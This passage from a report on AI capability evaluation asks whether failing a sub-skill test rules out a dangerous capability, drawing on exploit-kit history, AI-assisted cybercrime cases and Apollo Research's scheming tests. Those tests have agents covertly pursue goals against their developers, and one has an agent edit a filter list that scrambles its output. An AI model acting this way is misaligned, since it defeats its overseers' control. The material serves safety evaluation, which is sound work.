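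Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making a model more accurate on individual steps can give it a new ability. In their example, a model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the whole task 0.24% of the time. If training raises accuracy on each step to 70%, that rises to about 17%. To test this, they trained models on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them sequences of up to five operations. The models could now solve sequences they could not solve before, and their accuracy closely tracked the product of their accuracies on the individual steps.

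The disagreement is partly about how many failures prove that a model lacks an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a task as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% success rate would often fail that test, but it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in about 1,200 attempts. If one success in that many attempts is enough, the model had the ability before training.

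Recent experiments mostly support the view that reinforcement learning makes rare successes common. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a model's success rate with one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had an untrained model solve a set of competition problems, replacing its next token with the trained model's choice only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training, while making the untrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%.

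These experiments used fairly small models, and the result may depend on the training method. If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has no successful attempts to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that models need some outside structure, such as a curriculum, to start solving such problems.

A rare success is a warning to evaluators on either view, because an attacker with a good verifier may be able to use it immediately, and later training could make it routine.

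### When failed attempts are costly

Retrying works best when failures have few consequences and nobody notices them. A bank card's four-digit PIN has as many possibilities as the bicycle lock, but a thief has only a 0.03% chance of guessing it if the cash machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses.

Suppose an attack on a company works 1% of the time, and each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The attacker's chance of eventually succeeding is about 17%, compared with close to 100% if there were no risk of detection. If the company uses common software, the attacker can avoid some of this risk by installing a copy, failing on it thousands of times in private, and using only the exploit that works. Detection works better against steps that depend on the particular target, such as guessing an employee's password or moving through the company's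 own network.

Repeated attempts also help less when the results are slow or unclear. AISI suggests that extra computing power may bring smaller gains where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. On a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. *Beyond Success Rate* found no meaningful benefit from extra budget on a defensive security task, where an agent must find the right evidence and work out what happened.

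In a laboratory, every attempt also takes time and materials. The bacterial exercise that novices tried at Los Alamos takes about three days, so 300 attempts in a row would take nearly two and a half years. A well-equipped laboratory could shorten this by running many experiments at once, as in the search for working viral genomes, but a novice with one bench could not.

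## Exploit kits and attackers who lack the skills

Computer criminals have often done harm that they lacked the skill to do alone. Breaking into a computer through its web browser, for example, takes an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it. Few people can find such a flaw and write the code, but by 2006 criminals could get exploits ready-made, much as an agent can find a published one online during a test. An evaluator who listed exploit writing as a bottleneck would have been wrong to assume that anyone who couldn't do it was harmless.

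### What an exploit kit does

An exploit kit is a bundle of exploits for browsers and for plug-ins, the add-ons that browsers once needed to play video or open documents. It runs on a web server and attacks visitors. *Manufacturing Compromise* (Grier, Ballard and colleagues, 2012) describes the usual sequence. Someone opens a page, often on a legitimate site that criminals have tampered with, and the page redirects the browser to the kit's server. The kit checks which browser and plug-ins the visitor has and chooses a matching exploit. If the exploit works, the kit installs a program chosen by the attacker, such as one that steals passwords.

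The earliest kit that Grier and colleagues mention is MPack, from 2006. Makers at first sold kits for a one-off fee. One called Phoenix cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole, which became the most popular kit, was the first to be rented, at prices from $50 for an hour to $500 for a month. Its author set up the server, registered the web addresses and kept the exploits up to date. According to Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade*, people with limited computer skills could use kits because most had a simple web page for logging in and viewing victims, and some came with a period of customer support.

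Grier and colleagues measured the exploit kit trade in the spring of 2012, starting from about 77,000 malicious web addresses. Of the sites where attacks began, 47% led to a kit, including 28% that led to Blackhole. The true shares may be higher, because most of the other sites led straight to a harmful program and the researchers couldn't tell whether a kit was involved. Blackhole installed a wider range of malicious programs than any other kit, which suggests it had many separate customers. Screenshots of its control panel showed it taking over 9–14% of the computers it attacked, though the researchers call this evidence anecdotal.

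For these customers, the kit was a usable bypass. They broke into real computers without being able to write an exploit.

### How the trade divides the work

Some services left even less to the customer, who supplied a program and paid for each computer on which the service installed it. The service then bought visitors from website owners and sent them to an exploit kit. One such service used Blackhole and paid between $0.80 and $3.00 per thousand visits. If Blackhole's success rate held, the service paid at most about three cents for the visitors needed to infect one computer.

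Even kit makers relied on other people's skills. Krebs on Security's *Crimeware Author Funds Exploit Buying Spree* (2013) reports that Blackhole's author was buying exploits from others for a second, more expensive kit.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, explain how criminal tools turned into services. Programmers first sold tools that were hard to use, and a second market developed for help setting them up. Selling the tool and the help together as a service then became more profitable. Customers of a "booter", for instance, pay someone else to flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. GPT-4o did something similar to a test server in CVE-Bench.

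Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, works in a similar way. A developer supplies the program, and partners called affiliates break into organisations, install it and share the ransom with the developer. An affiliate can buy access from a group that specialises in breaking into networks.

This division of labour deskills the people who run the services as well as their customers. Much of the work is administration and customer support, and Hughes and colleagues cite earlier research that found the workers bored, underpaid and overworked. Members of hacking forums argue over whether people who run booters count as hackers.

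### What the customer still had to do

A kit could infect only computers with a flaw it could exploit, and someone still had to attract visitors with vulnerable computers. Defenders also kept removing or blocking the web addresses that hosted kits. Grier and colleagues found that these addresses lasted a median of 2.5 hours, so attackers had to keep replacing them.

Then the customer had to turn an infected computer into money. Krebs on Security's *'Blackhole' Exploit Kit Author Gets 7 Years* (2016) says that most of Blackhole's customers used it to build networks of computers infected with programs that steal from bank accounts. Even with a stolen password, someone still had to move the money out of the account without the bank stopping the payment or the police tracing it. Hughes and colleagues argue that getting money out, administration and dealing with customers limit many criminal businesses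 more than programming does. Customers also had to avoid arrest, which Blackhole's author failed to do.

An evaluator who assumed that attackers needed to write exploits would therefore have been wrong about the first premise of the rule-out inference. The evaluator could still have found bottlenecks in other steps of the crime.

### After the arrest of Blackhole's author

Russian authorities arrested Blackhole's author, known as Paunch, in the autumn of 2013. The service that updated the kit shut down on 4 October, according to eWEEK's *Blackhole Exploit Services Shut Down After Reported Arrest of Creators*. Cisco Talos' *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king* reports that Blackhole's exploits were soon a week and a half old and its use fell almost to zero within weeks. Customers who couldn't write exploits couldn't keep the kit working once Paunch stopped supplying new ones.

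The arrest seems to have hurt the wider trade too. Cisco (2014) found that the number of active exploit kits had dropped by 87%, although some of Blackhole's rivals had become busier. But the trade survived, and Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) lists several kits that were spreading ransomware. It says they most often targeted Adobe Flash, a plug-in installed on more than a billion systems.

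Changes to browsers probably did more lasting damage to exploit kits. Browsers began to update themselves, kept web pages better separated from the rest of the computer, and gradually stopped running plug-ins. Adobe ended support for Flash at the end of 2020. Kits lost their easiest targets, and criminals turned more to stolen passwords and to tricking people into installing harmful programs.

AI models could make unskilled attackers less dependent on a supplier like Paunch. A kit contains a fixed set of exploits that become less useful as people update their software, whereas a model can write new code. Companies can ban a user from the models they host, but they can't withdraw a model that the user has already downloaded.

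### Unskilled attackers with AI models

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes an early example, a criminal who used Claude to write and market several versions of ransomware, then sold them in an existing criminal market. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) presents this as a case of low-skilled attackers running more complex operations. The case is weak evidence of harm because buyers would still have had to break into an organisation and collect a ransom.

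The same report describes North Korean workers who obtained remote jobs at technology companies by fraud. North Korea used to spend years training people for this. Anthropic says that workers who couldn't write basic code or professional English could now use a model for both, and so pass technical interviews and keep their jobs. A company that relied on a coding interview to screen out impostors was making a rule-out inference, which failed because applicants who couldn't code could pass with a model's help.

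In February 2026 Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found an attacker with clearly limited technical skills. Its report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group that broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices, which protect company networks, in over 55 countries. The owners had left the devices reachable from the internet with weak passwords and no second login step, so the attacker got in without exploiting any flaw in the devices.

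The attacker used at least two commercial AI models to generate attack plans and many small programs. AWS says so much custom software would normally suggest a well-resourced team. Once inside a network, the attacker mostly used well-known attack tools that anyone can download. In several organisations, the attacker copied the complete database of login details and targeted the backups, which AWS interprets as possible preparation for ransomware.

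The attacker made little progress against better-defended targets, and their own notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed off access. The models gave accurate instructions, but the attacker couldn't adapt when a system differed from the plan or work out why an exploit had failed. The attacker also left plans and stolen data unencrypted on a public server, which is how AWS learned so much about the operation.

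A test of exploit writing would have shown that this attacker lacked the skill. But it would have predicted the harm poorly, because the attacker moved on to organisations where the skill wasn't necessary.

### Extortion and political attacks

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) goes further and states that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". One of its cases is a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and broke into at least 14 of them. Claude helped the activist write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw in website software and build a site where people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

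The activist also used ready-made software for running AI agents in attacks, data from other people's breaches, and access to Claude stolen from paying customers. As many as 28 of the targets may have kept the activist out. This case is weaker evidence about unskilled attackers than the one from AWS, because Anthropic doesn't establish what the activist could have done without a model, and someone who could direct a project of this size may already have been a capable programmer.

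Anthropic also disrupted several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The people directing the agents may often not have understood the systems they were stealing from. Most of the break-ins began with stolen logins or access keys, as such crimes did before AI. People still chose the targets and worked out how to make money from the data. One affiliate carelessly exposed details of their own servers.

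The report covers the most notable cases, so it is weak evidence of how often attackers succeed. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader group of 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. Of these, 69% used Claude to prepare tools for attacks, mainly malicious software. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, the skill that Gekker and colleagues chose to test in their example of an attack from inside a company.

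Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score based on the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage. The user's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers* reports that the least skilled users used about 16 attack techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

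The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The score also depends partly on what people asked the model to do, so a high score doesn't mean the attack worked.

### Working exploits overnight

A newer model may be able to write the kind of exploit that the attacker in the AWS case could not. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious software flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit the next morning.

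This ability appeared quickly. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in part of the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits. A month before they published these results, Anthropic had said that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate, but a forecast based on it of what an unskilled person could soon do with a model would have been wrong almost immediately.

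The story about the engineers is an anecdote, with no count of how many people tried or how often the model failed. Engineers at an AI company can program, and they can afford more computing than most novices. Carlini and colleagues' search for flaws in one operating system took about a thousand runs and cost nearly $20,000. Anthropic at first gave the model only to selected partners, and its September report found no malicious hacking with models of this class. The overnight exploits show that people can produce exploits without the usual skills, but they don't yet show that criminals have done so.

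### What people on crime forums achieve

Hughes and colleagues, who are independent of the AI companies, studied more ordinary criminals. They searched over 100 million posts from underground forums for discussions of AI, and read more than 3,000 of the threads started between November 2022 and December 2025. They later added a smaller sample that ran to July 2026.

Hughes and colleagues found that models mostly saved time for people who could already program. The models gave beginners little help compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Several sellers offered chatbots supposedly built for crime, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these helped beginners make working tools. People claiming to be the developers of one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The researchers also found no credible account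 of anyone on the forums using a model to discover a new flaw.

Many more forum members began programming with Claude in early 2026, but mainly for the routine software that any business needs. Beginners complained that they still couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. AI had a clearer effect on spam, fake social media accounts and romance scams, which criminals had already automated heavily.

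Beginners also learn from other hackers and want to belong to their community, which a chatbot doesn't offer. In that respect, hacking resembles laboratory work, where people argue that a novice needs a mentor.

Hughes and colleagues could see only open forums. Organised gangs and closed groups may behave differently, and someone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. The researchers reply that if AI had greatly helped unskilled criminals, people would by now be selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier methods. This argument is reasonable for widespread methods, but it doesn't rule out a few successful attackers working alone.

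### How far packaged skill spreads harm

Some people conclude from this history that once somebody packages a skill, the ability to do harm spreads quickly to people who could never have developed that skill. They can point to Blackhole's many customers and to the attacker who got into more than 600 devices in less than six weeks. Others conclude that most unskilled users achieve little and that defenders catch up, based on the complaints on the forums, Blackhole's rapid collapse and browsers closing off the kits' most common targets.

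The sources disagree partly because they describe different people. AI companies and cloud providers publish their most striking cases, while the forums show what ordinary members do. Both accounts can be accurate. If 99 beginners fail and one breaks into hundreds of networks, the typical beginner has gained nothing from AI, but the damage is still large. Evaluators concerned with severe harm should give more weight to the rare successes.

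Packaged skill clearly works against people and organisations with weak defences. There is much less evidence that it gets unskilled attackers into well-defended systems, where the attacker in the AWS case failed repeatedly. An evaluator worried about critical infrastructure would therefore need to know how well defended it is. Models like Claude Mythos Preview could change this picture, since many well-defended systems contain undiscovered flaws that such models might find.

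In Hughes and colleagues' results, models did little for beginners, partly because beginners could already get scripts and rent services, so a lack of programming skill was not holding them back. This is a reason to expect less additional harm from AI, but it also means that an attacker's inability to program was never good evidence of safety.

Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, as earlier tools for finding software flaws did, but they warn that the transition may be "tumultuous". The transition was long for exploit kits, which were still spreading ransomware through Flash ten years after MPack appeared.

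## How to test whether a sub-skill is necessary

When evaluators test many models on a hard task and on a sub-skill it may depend on, the two scores usually rise together, but this is weak evidence of dependence. Spelling doesn't require long division, yet children's scores in the two also rise together because older children have had more lessons in both.

### Scores that rise together

AI models resemble the schoolchildren in this respect, since larger and better-trained models do better at almost everything. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Because so much of the variation is shared, scores on most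 sub-skill tests will correlate with scores on most harder tasks.

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between scores on a simple test of adaptability and scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix real software bugs. One of the paper's stand-in tests takes an agent only about ten steps, so evaluators could save a lot of money by using such tests to predict results on longer ones. But the correlation doesn't show that an agent must be adaptable to fix bugs, and it might disappear if a developer trained a model heavily on programming alone.

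A low correlation doesn't prove that two abilities are independent. If every model in a comparison reads English well, their reading scores will hardly vary and so can't track their scores on other tasks, even though they all need to read the questions. Haznitrama and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between models' average benchmark scores and their scores on a picture puzzle that psychologists use to measure abstract reasoning in people. Perhaps models don't need that kind of reasoning for most benchmarks, but the comparison covered at most ten models.

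Evaluators can also look at where models fail. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) gave agents 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated shop for computer parts. Weaker models mostly failed at using tools and planning, while the strongest failed at common-sense reasoning. This pattern doesn't show that an agent must be able to use tools and plan before it can reason with common sense. A model that can't search the customer database never reaches the part of the task that requires common sense, so its failures don't show whether it has any. Ritchie and colleagues also say that these abilities overlap and can develop in parallel.

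### Conjunctive and compensatory models

People who design school exams have a similar problem, because one question often draws on several skills. *Misspecifying Non-Compensatory as Compensatory IRT* (Tamano, Hino and Mochihashi, 2025) gives the example of the equation x/5 + 3/10 = 2x. A pupil needs to understand both fractions and equations to solve it, and being excellent at one doesn't make up for being unable to do the other. Statistical models that work this way are called conjunctive, or non-compensatory, whereas in a compensatory model a strong skill can make up for a weak one.

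Suppose a task draws on two skills, and A and B are a model's levels in them. In their simplest forms, the two statistical models give these chances of success:

conjunctive: σ(A − a) × σ(B − b)

compensatory: σ(A + B − d)

Here a, b and d are difficulties, and σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. The conjunctive model multiplies two probabilities, so a low one drags down the result however high the other is. The compensatory model adds the skills first. If every difficulty is 0, a strong skill is 3 and a weak skill is −1, the predictions are:

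| Skill levels | Conjunctive | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| Strong in both | 91% | Over 99% |
| Strong in one, weak in the other | 26% | 88% |
| Weak in both | 7% | 12% |

The rule-out inference assumes that the harder task is conjunctive, meaning that it requires every sub-skill. The alternative is a compensatory task, where strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. Evaluators can tell the two apart only by testing AI models with uneven skills, because the predictions are close for all others. Such AI models are hard to find when skills rise together. Tamano and colleagues cite earlier simulations in which researchers generated answers from a conjunctive statistical model, then fitted both conjunctive and compensatory models to them. Both estimated skills about equally well, especially when the skills were highly correlated. *Dynamical Non-compensatory Multidimensional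 IRT Model Using Variational Approximation* (2026) also describes their estimates as quite similar. The errors are larger for people with uneven skills. In other simulations, fitting the compensatory model to conjunctive data substantially underestimated the stronger skill of learners who were good at one thing and bad at another.

DINA, a simpler conjunctive model, treats each skill as something a student either has or lacks. It uses a table called a Q-matrix, which *Applying Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Mechanics Concept Inventories* (2024) defines as a record of which skills each question requires. Students who have all the required skills answer correctly unless they slip, and the rest can only guess. *On the Identifiability of Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) explains a related model, DINO, which requires just one of the listed skills.

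*Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DINA to language models because multi-step mathematics questions often require several skills at once. This is a reasonable starting assumption, but it restates the first premise of the rule-out inference. The estimated guessing rate can be used to partly check it. A model that lacks a required skill should get a four-option question right about 25% of the time by guessing. If such models succeed much more often, they probably have another way to solve the question.

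Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, tested which kind of statistical model best fits AI planning. They gave AI models from three families 1,040 questions about planning puzzles, such as which actions are possible now and which goals are still reachable. A conjunctive model with two skills fitted best overall. The first skill, working out what a single action would do, improved with larger AI models and longer reasoning. The second, working out what the puzzle as a whole allows, hardly improved. The conjunctive model correctly predicted 86.1% of answers held back from the analysis, compared with 84.7% for both a compensatory model and a model with a single general ability.

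This is some evidence that strength in one kind of planning doesn't make up for weakness in the other. But the compensatory model was a weak comparison, because it added each AI model's two skills together with equal weight. That gives one number per AI model, so it could hardly do better than a model with a single ability. A fairer version would let some questions depend more on one skill and some on the other, as Tamano and colleagues' model does. Huang and colleagues also inferred the two skills from patterns in the answers, rather than changing an AI model's skills and measuring the effect.

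### Supplying one step at a time

A more direct test is to change the information a model has about one step and see whether its final answer changes. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu, Potetz and colleagues, 2026) does this with CADET, a set of ten picture and video tasks that include adding up dice, finding the way through a maze and explaining events in traffic. The researchers split the tasks into 46 smaller ones and recorded which steps each depends on. To read the top of a die, for example, a model has to find the die and identify its top face.

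They then tested 12 models with each earlier step in one of three states:

- Correct: the prompt includes the step's question and the right answer, sometimes with a box or path drawn on the image.
- Wrong: the prompt includes the question and a plausible wrong answer. If the right number is 5, the wrong one might be 4 or 7.
- Left out: the prompt doesn't mention the step, and the model has to manage it alone.

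Two scores summarise how much a step matters. The N-Score measures how necessary it is, as the share of successes that a model loses when every other answer is in the prompt and this one is missing. The S-Score measures how far the step is sufficient, as the share of failures that the model avoids when the prompt contains this answer alone. If P stands for accuracy on the whole task, the most useful versions are:

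N = (P with all answers − P with all but this one) ÷ P with all answers

S = (P with only this answer − P with no answers) ÷ (1 − P with no answers)

A negative result counts as zero. Other versions of the score compare correct answers with wrong ones. All of these scores are lower limits, because an extra answer may help some attempts and hurt others, and the averages show only the net effect.

In one task, models have to put several views of a scene in the order in which they happened. Accuracy was 0.27 without help and 0.65 when the prompt included the correct answer to the second of five earlier steps. The S-Score is therefore (0.65 − 0.27) ÷ (1 − 0.27), or about 0.52, which means that this answer removed about half of the failures. But when the researchers tested each step separately, models did worst on the fifth, so an evaluator who assumed that the lowest-scoring step was the bottleneck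 would have chosen the wrong one.

Across the benchmark, too, supplying the answer to the single most helpful step gave 84% of the improvement from supplying the answers to all steps, but that step rarely had the lowest score. On tasks where the final answer depended on many steps, the answer to the most helpful step gave 76% of the full improvement, while the answer to the lowest-scoring step gave only 36%.

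Giving models the correct answers to earlier steps also changed which abilities looked weakest. Without those answers, models scored 41% on what Hu and colleagues call cognitive tasks, such as counting and explaining causes, their lowest score on any kind of task. With them, they scored 72%, above their results on spatial and temporal tasks. Many apparent reasoning failures had started with a mistake in reading the image.

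### What the scores imply about necessity

You can also compare the scores with those a conjunctive task would produce. Suppose a task needs three independent steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time. It completes the whole task 21.6% of the time without help and 36% of the time when given one correct answer, so S is 0.18. When given all three answers it always succeeds, and with one missing it succeeds 60% of the time. N is therefore 0.40, so removing one answer has a larger effect than supplying one.

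On a CADET task about counting notes in sheet music, the pattern was the opposite. Withholding the answer to one visual step eliminated only 4–16% of the models' successes, but supplying just one answer eliminated 51–59% of their failures. The steps were clearly not independent. The answer to one probably helped the models with the others, and they could use the rest to make up for a missing answer.

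However, a low N-Score doesn't prove that a model can do without a skill. The researchers left out an answer but did not remove the model's ability to find it, so a model that already has the skill will lose little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a necessary skill can have low scores for this reason.

The four strongest models generally lost less than the others when one answer was missing, especially on tasks with many steps. A step can therefore be a bottleneck for one model but not for a better one. Evaluators who find that today's models need a skill would have to repeat the test on the next model before relying on the result.

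Supplying wrong answers made all 12 models worse at perception and spatial tasks, but it slightly improved 10 of the 12 on cognitive tasks. Average accuracy on the cognitive tasks rose from 41% to 45%. One possible reason is that the sub-questions showed the models how to break up the problem. To check, Hu and colleagues gave two models the sub-questions without any answers, and the models' accuracy across all kinds of task rose from 53% to 58%. Correct answers in text alone raised it to 71%. The wrong answers may also have helped because they were close to the right ones. A model given "4" when the correct answer is 5 still has a rough estimate.

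CADET can't settle whether a dangerous capability requires a given skill, because its tasks are all visual and people decided which steps each one depends on. Being given an answer is also different from having a skill. A model that can judge camera angles can check its judgement, apply it to a new picture and notice when a later step contradicts it, whereas a model given one answer can only use or ignore it. The answer may also reveal the solution. In the maze task, every step has the same answer as the whole task, so the researchers had to withhold the text and mark only the path so far.

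### Apollo Research's check of its warning tests

CADET measures how steps affect a task that models can already attempt. Precursor tests have to give warning of a capability that may not exist yet, so evaluators can check those tests only once it appears. Apollo Research ran such a check in July 2025, using two sets of its own tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers or users don't share.

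By May 2024, Apollo Research had built precursor tests for two abilities it considered necessary for scheming: reasoning about oneself while carrying out a task, and keeping track of what other people know. In a test of the second ability, an agent had to use a doctor's email to order supplies for a gender reveal party without letting the user find out the baby's sex. In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself, in which agents discover that their goal conflicts with their developers' goals.

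Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, which differed mainly in the number of hints. In the easy version of the party test, the agent was told to delete anything that might give the secret away, while in the hard version it was told only to keep the surprise. Apollo Research ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models.

Scores on the precursor tests had a correlation of 0.816 with a measure of general capability. For the scheming tests, the correlation was 0.412, which was not statistically significant. The precursor tests thus predicted a model's scheming scores poorly. The easy precursor tests were somewhat useful for predicting results on the easy scheming tests, but the medium and hard ones did worse.

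The researchers also looked for a pair of cut-off scores that could serve as an alarm, such as no model scoring below 0.3 on the precursor tests and above 0.1 on the scheming tests. They tried 100 pairs at each level of difficulty. A pair missed a model if the model scored below the precursor cut-off but above the scheming cut-off. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming cut-off was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs did miss models. Apollo Research judged the error rates unacceptable for high-stakes decisions. It added that real forecasts would be worse, because nobody would know in advance which tests would predict best.

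The hard versions were misleading because they often depended on a single unusual insight. In one, an agent had to write an email containing a certain word, but a filter scrambled the word whenever the agent wrote it. The agent had to notice this and remove the word from the filter's list. The easy version explained the filter and named the file. Without that hint, even very capable models often didn't check whether something was changing their output, so they scored 0. A model could miss this trick and still be able to reason about a conflict with its developers.

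Each miss could mean that the first premise is false because scheming doesn't require the ability, or that the second premise is false because the model had the ability but the test failed to elicit it. Comparing scores can't show which explanation is right. The filter example suggests that poor elicitation caused at least some of the misses.

Apollo Research describes the work as a research note, less rigorous than a paper, and warns against drawing broad conclusions from its small set of tests. The scheming tests partly measured whether a model was inclined to scheme as well as whether it could. A capable model that chose not to scheme would get a low score, which would weaken any correlation between precursor abilities and scheming scores even if those abilities were necessary. Apollo recommends testing the capability of interest directly wherever possible.

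Precursors can predict a later ability when researchers understand how that ability develops. The clearest example is *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which studied small language models in which a known internal mechanism appears before a certain ability. Across 80 training runs, the ability took about 1.19 times as many training steps to appear as the mechanism did. If the mechanism appeared after 10,000 steps, for example, the ability would follow at about 11,900. Nobody has established a comparable rule for the most capable models, and evaluators rarely know the mechanism behind a dangerous capability.

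### A practical procedure

Evaluators should start by checking that the skill is really missing, using good prompts and any training that might bring it out. In the planning study, for example, Huang and colleagues trained a simple program to judge from the models' internal activity whether a proposed answer was valid. The program was right 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the models' own stated judgements. The models apparently held some information that they didn't use in their answers.

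The next step is to supply the skill, for instance by adding correct intermediate answers or having an expert do that part. If the model then completes the whole task, the missing skill was preventing it from succeeding. If it still fails, something else is also causing the failure. CADET's method needs 2 + 2k runs per problem to measure the effect of a single missing answer as well as a single supplied one, where k is the number of earlier steps. A problem with five such steps would take 12 runs, compared with 243 to test every combination of correct, wrong and missing answers.

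To test whether a task requires a skill, evaluators need to take the skill away from a model that succeeds at the task and see whether the model still succeeds. Supplying the skill can only show that it helps. Evaluators could filter the relevant material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, or switch off parts of the network, as Nikankin and colleagues did with rules for arithmetic. Both methods can damage other abilities, so evaluators also need to check that the model still does well on unrelated tasks. In a visual test, they can run a blind baseline, which removes the images.

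If a model succeeds at a task without the skill, the skill is not necessary for that task. Failure is weaker evidence that the skill is necessary, because another model, or the same model with more attempts, might succeed without it.

Evaluators should also run the sub-skill test and the whole task both with and without tools. A test without tools would miss a bypass like the short program for the Tower of Hanoi. Tools don't always help, though. When Huang and colleagues let agents keep notes in files while searching for a solution, seven of the eight models with a working setup did no better overall than when they reasoned in text.

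Finally, evaluators need to read the transcripts of successful attempts, because a score doesn't show how a model solved the task. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) proposes that a benchmark is not a valid test of an ability if a system without the underlying mechanism can pass it. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that errors in automated measures of scheming became apparent only when a person read what the models had done.

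In one customer-support task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to look up a customer with an email address it had made up. When the search failed, it corrected itself by searching with other details. An evaluator who saw only a pass mark might wrongly conclude that the model had stuck to the facts throughout. Records of tool use are more reliable than a model's account of its reasoning, which may not match what the model relied on, as Hu and colleagues point out. Evaluators can check their reading of a transcript by blocking the method it shows and running the task again. If the model still succeeds, it has at least one other method, and they can read the new transcript to find it.

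## What a failed sub-skill test says about the harder capability

Experiments can rarely prove that every model needs a particular sub-skill for a harder task, so evaluators usually have to interpret a failed test without knowing whether the skill is necessary. The failure still makes it less likely that the model has the harder capability, by an amount that depends mainly on how often a model with that capability would fail the test anyway.

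### How much a failure lowers the probability

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. They give it a sub-skill test that 90% of models without the capability would fail. Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have the capability and 800 wouldn't, and 720 of those 800 would fail the test.

If capable models nearly always need the sub-skill, few of them will fail the test for it. If 10 of the 200 capable models (5%) fail because the testers elicited the skill poorly, and 720 models without the capability also fail, then 1.4% of the 730 failing models have the capability. But if half of the capable models fail, mostly because they use a bypass, then 100 of the 820 failing models have it, or about 12%.

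The general formula is:

chance after a failure = (p × b) ÷ (p × b + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance before the test, b is the share of capable models that fail it, and f is the share of other models that fail it. With p at 20% and f at 90%, the results are:

| Capable models that fail | Chance that a failing model is capable |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 12.2% |
| 90% | 20% |

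In the last row the test is useless, because capable models fail it as often as the others do.

Better elicitation can lower b, the share of capable models that fail the test, only so far, because models that use a bypass will still fail. Suppose 30% of capable models use a bypass, and the test misses the skill in 20% of the rest. Then 44% of capable models fail, and a model that fails has a 10.9% chance of having the harder capability. Perfect elicitation would lower that chance only to 7.7%.

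A second sub-skill test may not help much either. If half of the models with the harder capability fail each test, and the failures are unrelated, failing the second test as well lowers the chance that a model has the capability from about 13% to about 7%. If the same workaround replaces both skills, the chance stays at about 13%. With an exploit kit, for example, customers didn't have to find a flaw or write the code to use it.

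The same failure is also less reassuring for a stronger model. If evaluators start with a 50% chance that the model has the harder capability, instead of 20%, and half of capable models fail the sub-skill test, the chance that the model has the capability after failing is 36%.

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often models with a dangerous capability fail a sub-skill test. *Safety case template for frontier AI* treats each of its claims as true or false, but suggests that developers could assign probabilities instead. They would then have to estimate b and defend the estimate.

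### The argument that tests can't set an upper limit

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that fails a test might have succeeded with more training, better tools or different prompts, and evaluators have "no principled methods to tell whether capabilities are being optimally elicited".

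A model may also pick up a missing skill during a task, since models can learn from material in their prompts. Coscientist did something like this when it read a manual and corrected its program for a laboratory device. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails every component test would look safe, but it might learn enough during the task to reach the required level on all of them.

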